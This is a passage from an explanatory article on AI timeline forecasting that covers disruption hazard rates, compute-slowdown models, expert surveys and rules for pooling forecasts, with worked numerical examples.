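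At 3% a year, the chance of at least one disruption is 11% over 4 years and 36% over 15. Multiplying 3% by 15 would give 45%, which is too high because it counts futures with two disruptions twice. The 3% rate is realistic for at least one risk, since the superforecasters' 14% chance of a Taiwan conflict within five years implies that rate if the risk is constant.

The yearly rate equivalent to a probability over a long period is −ln(1 − probability) divided by the number of years. The table lists this rate for three of the events Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider, not adjusted for whether the event would delay AI.

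| Event | Over 20 years | Rate per year | Over 4 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 2.6% | 10% | 32% |
| Pandemic like that of 1918 | 18% | 1.0% | 4% | 14% |
| Depression | 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| At least one of the three | 56% | 4.1% | 15% | 46% |

The rates for independent events add up, which is why the last row has a rate of 4.1%. The probabilities don't.

Rates also change over time. In May 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2025, a 29% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Those numbers imply a hazard of nearly 6% a year in the late 2020s and a little over 3% in the early 2030s. When the hazard changes, the forecaster adds up the yearly rates and uses the total in place of rate × years.

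Under this formula, the forecaster can't choose the weights and the baseline distribution separately, because a later baseline date leaves more time for something to go wrong. For example, suppose the undisrupted arrival date is equally likely to be 4 or 15 years away, and the hazard is 3% a year. The chance of disruption before arrival is 11% in the first case and 36% in the second, so the disruption weight is their average, about 24%. Disruption also removes more of the late arrivals than the early ones, so among the futures that avoid it, the chance of arrival in year 4 rises from 50% to 58%.

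A simulation can handle this by drawing a baseline arrival date and a date for the next disruption in each run. If the disruption comes first, the run moves to the disruption branch, which needs its own estimate of the delay. Otherwise, the run keeps its baseline date. With the running example's baseline and a 3% annual hazard, 12.5% of runs would have a disruption before the milestone. This is slightly more than the 11% at the four-year median because later arrival dates leave more time for a disruption.

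If shocks at a constant rate were the only reason to leave the baseline, the running example's 40% for its other two branches would require a hazard of about 12% a year. That is three times the combined rate for war, pandemic and depression in the table. The 40% is plausible only if much of it comes from regulation or a technical dead end. A dead end doesn't have a hazard rate in the same sense as a war, because current methods either can reach the milestone or can't, and the chance that they can't doesn't grow with the length of the forecast period. The simulation should therefore give a dead end a fixed weight and use hazards only for events.

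Faster AI progress may also raise the yearly risk of disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030. The estimates are 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise expect progress towards AGI to make war and regulation more likely. A fast baseline therefore leaves less time for disruption but may carry a higher risk each year. If it does, a forecaster who only shortens the period will give disruption too little weight.

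The event behind a hazard must also be one that would delay the milestone. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That number would be far too high as the weight of a regulation branch, because a government can hold up a release while development continues. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The models returned on 1 July, according to an analysis Lawfare published in October, and a 19-day interruption is too short to affect a forecast measured in years.

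### Shocks already in the trend

A baseline extrapolated from past data may already include some disruption. Suppose AI progressed steadily for nine of the past ten years and stopped for one because of a pandemic. A line fitted to the whole decade has a slope 10% lower than the rate in an undisturbed year, so it predicts that the same amount of progress will take another ten years, including one lost year. A forecaster who adds a year for the next pandemic gets 11 years and has counted that disruption twice.

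The same problem affects real trends that run through 2020 and 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that COVID-19 disrupted semiconductor supply chains for years, so a trend in AI capabilities over that period already reflects a pandemic and a chip shortage. The forecaster should either remove the affected years and estimate the hazard of all such shocks, or keep the trend and add branches only for shocks worse than any in the data. The second option is usually easier, because nobody knows exactly how fast AI would have progressed without COVID-19. The forecaster can still add a branch for a war over Taiwan, which no recent trend includes. A short trend may also contain more or less disruption than usual, so even if it includes one shock, it may not reflect the long-run rate.

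### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios in an expert survey may not be suitable branches, and the percentages experts give them may not be probabilities that can serve as weights. Both problems arose in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the first LEAP report. It asked panelists about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

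Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed large advances. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and produce songs as good as a major label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. None of the three scenarios described a world in which progress stalled in 2025. A member of the research team replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so the slow one also covered anything slower. That makes the set exhaustive, but it puts stagnation in a branch whose description assumes large advances. Nobody can tell how much of the 28% was for the slow scenario as written and how much was for slower progress.

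One critic put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well below 0.1%. That now looks much too pessimistic for intellectual work, and the part of the scenario in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems has turned out to be too slow. The same report gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. A forecaster who redraws the scenarios today should still include a stagnation scenario, but one that starts from what AI can already do.

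The 23% had a separate problem. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030, which can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. For example, an expert might think rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expect 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%. Another expert who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects shares of 80% and 4%, would also get 23%. If they reported the most likely share instead, the first expert would answer 15% and the second 4%. At least one respondent later said that they had misread the question as asking for a probability, so the average probably mixes several kinds of answer.

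The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A vote share can't serve as a branch weight, but the researchers had a reasonable case for asking experts to forecast one. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. The researchers also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

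Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same scenarios but asked for probabilities that sum to one. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. These probabilities are much closer to a set of weights, although respondents still had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose. The scenarios describe what AI can do and not how widely people use it, so the weights don't cover laws or habits that slow adoption without slowing progress in AI's capabilities.

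The estimates vary considerably depending on who is asked. Across all experts, the median probability of rapid progress was 10% in this survey and 20% in a shortened version that LEAP ran in February 2026. Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in sample or timing could explain the gap. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. A forecaster who takes weights from such a survey should therefore try several sets and see how much the arrival date changes.

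As with LEAP's AGI forecast, medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The experts' median probabilities were 30% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid, which sum to 90%. They need rescaling before they can be used in a mixture, and dividing each by 0.9 gives 33%, 56% and 11%. Averages sum to 100%, so they can be used directly.

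## Estimating arrival dates inside a disrupted branch

A disruption branch needs its own arrival dates as well as a weight. If the disruption would pause AI research, the forecaster can add a delay to the baseline date. If it would slow research down, the forecaster can rerun the baseline model with slower inputs. If it would end research, the forecaster can assume that the milestone never arrives.

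### Adding a random delay

In a simulation, the forecaster should draw a new delay for each run, because using the average delay every time gives a different answer. Suppose a disruption delays the running example's baseline by 1, 4 or 10 years with equal probability. Moving the baseline later by the average delay, 5 years, gives a 28% chance of arrival by year 8. Applying the three delays separately gives chances of 87%, 50% and 0%, which average 46%.

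Engineering estimates can sometimes suggest how long a delay to assume. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to develop AI, estimated that building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years, including permits. That is a reasonable starting point for estimating the delay if a war destroys the leading factories. The delay to AI could be shorter, because companies would still have the chips they already bought, or longer if the war also hit the firms that make the factories' equipment.

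A fixed delay moves every milestone by the same amount. This makes sense for a pause, but in a slowdown the lost time accumulates, so later milestones slip further.

### Rerunning a model with slower inputs

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI progress would change if growth in compute, the amount of computation used to develop AI, slowed down. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, timed on skilled people, that AI agents complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

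They start by writing the time horizon as Y = F(A × C), where C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. It follows that:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a fourfold annual growth rate gives a twofold one.

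The next equation is a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at current growth rates, the gap to this steady state halves within months.

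Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate, g, and:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's growth rate.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons mostly reflect compute. For most of the 30 data points, the researchers inferred the horizon from benchmark scores. They fitted a single slope to the logarithms of horizon and compute, which explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after they adjusted for some models' inefficient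 balance of size and training data.

That is reasonable evidence for a constant γ over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the curve flattens a little at the top. The experiment provides no evidence about the research equation, which matters just as much for the forecast. If algorithms would improve nearly as fast with less compute for experiments, a slowdown would delay arrival much less. We can't tell from the historical trend whether they would, because compute, staff and algorithms all grew together.

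### The projected delays

To project compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for a one-month horizon is seven years at 80% reliability, while a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years later.

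Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a fraction r of its old rate, a milestone that was u years away when the slowdown began will take u/r years instead. At seven months per doubling, a one-month horizon would normally arrive about 14 months after a one-week horizon. Raising the reliability to 80% adds about 16 months, because it makes the horizon about five times shorter in METR's data. The three delays roughly fit an r of one-third, which means that each extra year of the original wait adds roughly two years of delay.

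The delays could be even longer. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which γ falls as compute grows, and it matched the data slightly better. Under that curve, the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years.

These horizons differ from the milestones in most AI forecasts. METR (2026) cautions that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A milestone that requires such reliability would come later, and the disruption would delay it more.

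Lifland and Jurkovic's dates are already outdated. They took 15 minutes as the best 80% time horizon in early 2025, but by May 2026 METR had measured about three hours. The horizon grew about twelvefold in a little over a year, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced about a fourfold rise. If the faster pace continues, AI will pass more milestones before any slowdown begins.

OpenAI also raised its projected compute spending from $600bn to $856bn between February and July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The increase doesn't necessarily make the slowdown milder, because the model depends on how fast spending grows, not on the total. OpenAI could spend more early on and then slow its spending growth just as sharply.

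### What the compute model rules out

The model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve algorithms so effectively that progress accelerates without more compute. Its research equation includes experiments but no researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the equation, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because human hiring is slow. With the same parameters, if compute had been growing fourfold a year, the research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to make up for the halving. No company can hire people at that rate, but AI agents might supply that much research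 work for a while. If they do, the projected delays will be too long.

### AI 2027's simpler slowdown

The benchmarks-and-gaps model by Lifland and Jurkovic halves compute growth and the human contribution to research in the late 2020s, but has no theory connecting compute to algorithms. It attributes half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms and half to compute, so at that split, halving compute growth alone would slow progress by a quarter. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the same change slows progress by half because algorithmic progress slows too.

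Lifland and Jurkovic also allow AI to make up for some of the missing human work. Suppose AI has raised the pace of algorithmic research to 3 times its 2024 level, and the human contribution is then halved. If AI multiplies what people do, the pace falls to 1.5. If AI's work adds to theirs, the pace falls to 2.5. The model takes the geometric mean of the two, 1.9, a cut of about a third.

Handling the inputs separately is convenient for a disruption branch, because an export ban or a chip shortage might limit compute while researchers keep working. A forecaster can change one input without changing the other, but has to guess the size of each cut.

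The exact schedule made little difference to the AI 2027 medians. When Lifland revised it in May 2025, the new compute path moved the benchmarks-and-gaps median by two months, and the new workforce path moved it by four. Neither changed the time-horizon model's median. In both models, a large share of the simulated arrivals come before the slowdown or soon after it starts, so a slowdown mostly affects the later part of the distribution.

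### How plausible is a compute slowdown?

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gives a general reason to expect compute growth to slow. Investors usually expand compute in steps and wait to see whether each step pays off, but bigger steps take longer to build. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and an investment of around $300 billion may require new chip factories. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. This estimate is loose, since the same article later gives the increase as eight months, with four also plausible.

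Construction has gone well since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that training compute will probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the possible causes of a slowdown. Training compute could grow at the forecast rate even if the total supply of chips grows more slowly, because the largest training runs use only about 2.5% of installed capacity and can take a bigger share.

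That room for growth will eventually run out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. Epoch expects growth to slow at that point but not stop suddenly, because chips will keep improving and even constant spending adds to the stock of compute.

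The most recent figures don't clearly show a new slowdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but any further decline since 2024 is not statistically significant. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

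METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, but part of that speedup may come from more compute rather than from AIs doing research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $3 billion in the first.

The u/r rule turns these growth rates into dates. The table assumes that compute had been growing fourfold a year and that the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth. The last row approximates constant spending over the long run, since Epoch estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

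| Compute growth after the slowdown | Fraction of old rate (r) | Wait if the milestone was 2 years away | Wait if it was 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 0.79 | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.66 | 3.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 2-fold a year | 0.50 | 4.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 1.3-fold a year | 0.19 | 10.6 years | 26.4 years |

A fall to 2.5- or 3-fold growth around the end of the decade seems likely even without a shock, so it belongs in the baseline. The last row is a disruption, because spending would have to stop growing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, citing the nearly $50 billion that lenders provided for Anthropic's expansion. But Broadcom and Google, which both profit from the expansion, guaranteed much of that debt. Epoch also projected in June that capital spending by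 five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The more the industry relies on borrowing, the more a loss of confidence among lenders would slow it down.

### Stagnation and never

AI research has gone through "winters" before, periods when progress slowed and the field went dormant. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues say that the conditions for another remain plausible, and list a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes. However, they assume that the current trajectory largely continues, and they neither develop the stagnation scenario in detail nor give dates that a forecaster could use for such a branch.

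The slower-input method works well for tighter credit and compute bottlenecks, but not for a technical plateau, because extra compute would no longer lengthen the time horizon much and a value of γ taken from past growth would be wrong. A better method for a plateau is to estimate how long researchers would need to find a new approach, then how long that approach would take to reach the milestone, though both estimates are largely guesswork.

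Slower inputs can't produce a "never" branch. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon eventually passes any length as long as compute keeps growing. Even if compute stopped growing, their research equation would let algorithms keep improving, though at an ever slower rate. The forecaster therefore has to add "never" separately, and would need a reason such as a lasting worldwide ban rather than an ordinary recession.

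### The same weight with different dates

The table uses the same weights as the running example (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) and varies only the dates inside the disruption branch. The 2-year delay and the 15-year stall both shift the baseline distribution later.

| Disruption branch | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year delay | 48.8% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| 15-year stall | 40.3% | 58.0% | 89.9% |
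| Original stagnation branch (median 15 years) | 40.4% | 62.7% | 88.8% |
| Never | 40.3% | 58.0% | 60.0% |

For example, with a 2-year delay, the chance of arrival within 10 years is 0.6 × 0.967 + 0.3 × 0.917 = 0.855, where 0.917 is the baseline's chance of arrival by year 8.

Someone planning for the next ten years needs to know whether the disruption would be short or long, because the probability of arrival by then differs by more than 27 percentage points between the two. Whether a long disruption would ever end doesn't affect that plan, since the 15-year stall and "never" give the same probabilities up to year 15. By year 30, the short delay and the stall give almost the same probability, and "never" gives one 30 points lower.

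## Combining several models or forecasters

Most published timeline mixtures combine rival models of the same undisrupted future, or the views of several forecasters, rather than different scenarios such as peace and war or growth and stagnation. The weights express how much the person building the mixture trusts each model or forecaster. The formula is the same as for a mixture of scenarios, but it is harder to justify here. Exactly one scenario will turn out to be real, whereas three models can all be wrong, or can all agree because they rely on the same data.

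### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, using the algorithms of the time, to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra took six estimates from biology and gave each a wide probability distribution.

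| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
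| Evolution | Computation by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
| None of these | – | 10% |

To turn computation into dates, Cotra projected C(t), the computation that a developer could afford in year t, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. If Gᵢ(C) is the chance that C is enough according to anchor i, the forecast is:

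F(t) = w₁G₁(C(t)) + … + w₆G₆(C(t))

In a year when developers could afford the lifetime and short-horizon requirements but none of the larger ones, this would give 5% + 20% = 25%.

The last 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is right. If this share contributes no arrivals, F can never exceed 90%, as with the running example's never branch. But the share reflects doubt about the models, not a belief that the technology is impossible, so a forecaster who found a better model should move the weight to it.

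All six anchors depend on the same C(t). If budgets grow more slowly than Cotra projected, every component shifts later, and no choice of weights will prevent the error in the forecast. The later models have this weakness too.

### AI 2027's three growth curves

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from measurements of AI systems instead of from brains. The time-horizon model by Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolates from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025 to one long enough for a superhuman coder. Nobody knew whether the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate (exponential growth). Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to faster (superexponential) growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%.

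On the faster curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the slower curve 10% more. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take:

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Lifland's median estimates were 4.5 months for d and ten years for the required horizon. Ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings.

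| Growth | Lifland's weight | r | Time for 16.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 45% | 0.9 | 3.1 years |
| Exponential | 45% | 1 | 6.1 years |
| Slower | 10% | 1.1 | 14.0 years |

The model's own dates differ because it also varies these inputs and accounts for AI speeding up AI research. With everything else equal, the choice of curve still changes the wait by a factor of more than four.

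On the faster curve, where r is 0.9, an infinite number of doublings takes only d / (1 − r), or 45 months, so AI reaches any required horizon by then. Even if the initial horizon were 60 billion times shorter, at 15 nanoseconds, AI would reach the ten-year horizon only eight months later.

In May 2025 Lifland replaced the fixed 45% chance of superexponential growth with a schedule. A quarter of runs now start with superexponential growth, and the others can switch to it later, so a run can move from one mixture component to another. The chance of switching increases as the horizon gets longer, eventually passing 45%. Lifland argued that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon a lot should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential there.

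The schedule moved the time-horizon model's median five months later. It moved the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median one month earlier, because that model starts extrapolating from a longer horizon, where the new probabilities are higher. Lifland also stopped treating the 10% change per doubling as exact, which added a month to each median. Better modelling of diminishing returns to research had a larger effect, adding 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps median.

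### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good fit to past data, and that this one had neither. Many different curves fit the history of time horizons, and titotal saw little reason to give so much weight to the model's superexponential one. The model also reproduced the past poorly when titotal ran it backwards.

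The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. titotal had found a bug in how the code calculated AI's contribution to research, and fixing it moved the median nine months later. With the other corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group says the bug also caused most of the poor fit to the past. After the fix, the superexponential curve fits better and the exponential one worse, though the group admits the good fit is luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

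However, the group moved further from titotal's view on the weights. It now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a weight above 45%, for two reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a horizon that only doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. Second, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires general skill at managing long projects, which an AI that can do the 1,000-year tasks must already have.

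These are good arguments that growth will eventually become superexponential, if AI gets that far. They don't establish when superexponential growth will start or how quickly the doublings will shorten, and the dates depend on both. A horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before AI overtakes people, then rise much faster. So titotal was right that the 10% figure had little support, even if the group is right about the general shape of the growth.

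Later data don't yet show whether the superexponential or the exponential curve fits better. The 80% horizon rose twelvefold between early 2025 and May 2026. At Lifland's median doubling time, that rise should have taken 14 months on the superexponential curve and 16 on the exponential one, and the actual time was close to both.

The group's next model, from December 2025, was still very sensitive to this choice. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls superexponential growth could move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects that nobody can estimate this parameter well because time horizon is too poorly defined. It suggests using more direct measures of how much AI helps researchers.

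### The August 2026 model

The AI Futures Project added such a measure, coding uplift, in August 2026. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. In a simplified version of the calculation, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and uplift at Automated Coder at 20, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the calculation gives May 2028 for Automated Coder.

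The current uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the wait is 33 months if the uplift starts at 1.2 and 13 months if it starts at 4.

The full model forecasts the growth of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and then needs to know how much of it Automated Coder requires. It estimates this in three ways:

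- For uplift, it uses the current level and growth rate to work out how AI takes over coding tasks as effective compute increases, and finds the point at which AI can do them all.
- For revenue, it assumes that the leading AI developer's annual revenue grows exponentially with capability, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.
- For time horizon, it extrapolates METR's measurements to a required task length, as before.

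Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three forecasts, and the one based on uplift gets the most weight. The group finds it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would imply. The growth of uplift minus 1 also seems closer to exponential than the growth of time horizon. But time horizon is easier to measure. Revenue depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

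Neither this mixture nor the one in AI 2027 gives an explicit weight to "none of these", but the forecasters make a similar allowance by judgment. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This has about the same effect as giving 11–14% of the weight to an unknown model in which Automated Coder never arrives before 2035, which is close to the 10% Cotra left unassigned.

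### Agreement among the three methods

The three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without calculating what dates they would produce. He was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", and this made him slightly more confident.

How much confidence the agreement deserves depends on whether the methods would make the same mistakes. Suppose each estimate has a typical error of s years and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the three then has a typical error of:

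s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

With independent errors this is 0.58s, a large improvement. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.93s, which is hardly any.

The correlation is probably high. All three methods use the same forecast of effective compute and the same account of how AI speeds up research, and differ only in where they place Automated Coder on that path. The same people chose the parameters. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing them, but Lifland did see the simplified uplift model's output before setting the uplift parameters. The data series also overlap in what they measure, since better coding AI raises time horizons, uplift and revenue together.

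Agreement between the two forecasts still rules out some errors. If the required time horizon were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the forecast based on it should disagree with the one based on revenue, unless the revenue guess were equally wrong. The agreement is therefore some evidence about where Automated Coder lies on the path, but almost none about how fast AI companies are moving along it.

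In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. Tadepalli thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case the model's error was smaller. But if the November estimate is right, all three methods had the same error, and their agreement in August did not reveal it.

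A weighted mixture of three identical distributions is the same distribution, so agreement between methods doesn't by itself narrow the forecast. Kokotajlo's extra confidence was a separate adjustment, which a reader can accept or reject. A forecaster can test for shared errors by changing an input that every method uses, such as the growth of compute, and seeing whether all the dates move together.

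### Three rules for pooling

Averaging probabilities is only one way to combine forecasts. Statisticians call it the linear pool, and it uses the same formula as a mixture distribution.

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities. The forecaster raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product so that its total probability is one:

f(t) ∝ f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂

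The remaining rule averages quantiles. For each probability, the forecaster finds the date at which each distribution reaches that probability and averages the dates. If one person's p10 is 2 years away and another's is 9, the combined p10 is 5.5 years away.

To compare the rules, suppose the running example's two lognormals (medians of 4 and 15 years, sigmas of 0.5 and 0.4) come from two forecasters, and give each a weight of one half. The logarithmic pool of two lognormals is also lognormal, with:

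1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂² = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6.25 = 5.125

Sigma is therefore 0.44. The combined forecast's log median is the average of the two forecasters' log medians, weighted by wᵢ/σᵢ². This favours the narrower forecast and gives a median of 9.0 years.

| Rule | p10 | Median | p90 | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities | 2.6 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 34% | 56% |
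| Multiply densities | 5.1 | 9.0 | 15.8 | 9% | 60% |
| Average quantiles | 5.5 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 6% | 55% |

The linear pool gives arrival within five years about four times the probability that the logarithmic pool does, and more than five times the probability that quantile averaging does. The medians and the probabilities of arrival within ten years differ little between the rules.

The other two rules, multiplying densities and averaging quantiles, put the missing probability in the middle years. One forecaster gives an 11% chance of arrival between years 7 and 11, and the other gives 19%. The linear pool gives 15%, but multiplying densities gives 39% and averaging quantiles gives 40%. Both rules turn a disagreement between "soon" and "much later" into a fairly confident forecast for a period that neither forecaster thinks likely.

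The rules also treat "never" differently. If one forecaster gives it 10% and the other gives it 0%, the linear pool gives 5%. The logarithmic pool gives 0%, because it multiplies the forecasters' probabilities and a single zero makes the product zero. Quantile averaging gives 10%, because the average of a finite date and an infinite one is infinite. Neither 0% nor 10% is a sensible compromise, so anyone using one of those two rules should combine the probabilities of "never" separately and apply the rule only to the dates.

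### When each rule makes sense

Only the linear pool is correct for combining branches, because branches are mutually exclusive. It is also the only correct method for rival models when at most one can be right, as with Cotra's anchors. If training takes either about as much computation as a human lifetime or about as much as evolution, a confident forecast for the amount halfway between the two makes no sense.

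The linear pool also has a practical advantage for combining forecasters, because the combined probability of any event depends only on the probabilities they gave that event. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030, Halstead gave it 60% by then, and Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was three months later. With equal weights, the pooled probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 is about two-thirds, which can be calculated without the rest of their curves. McConway (1981) proved in *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools* that essentially only linear pools have this property.

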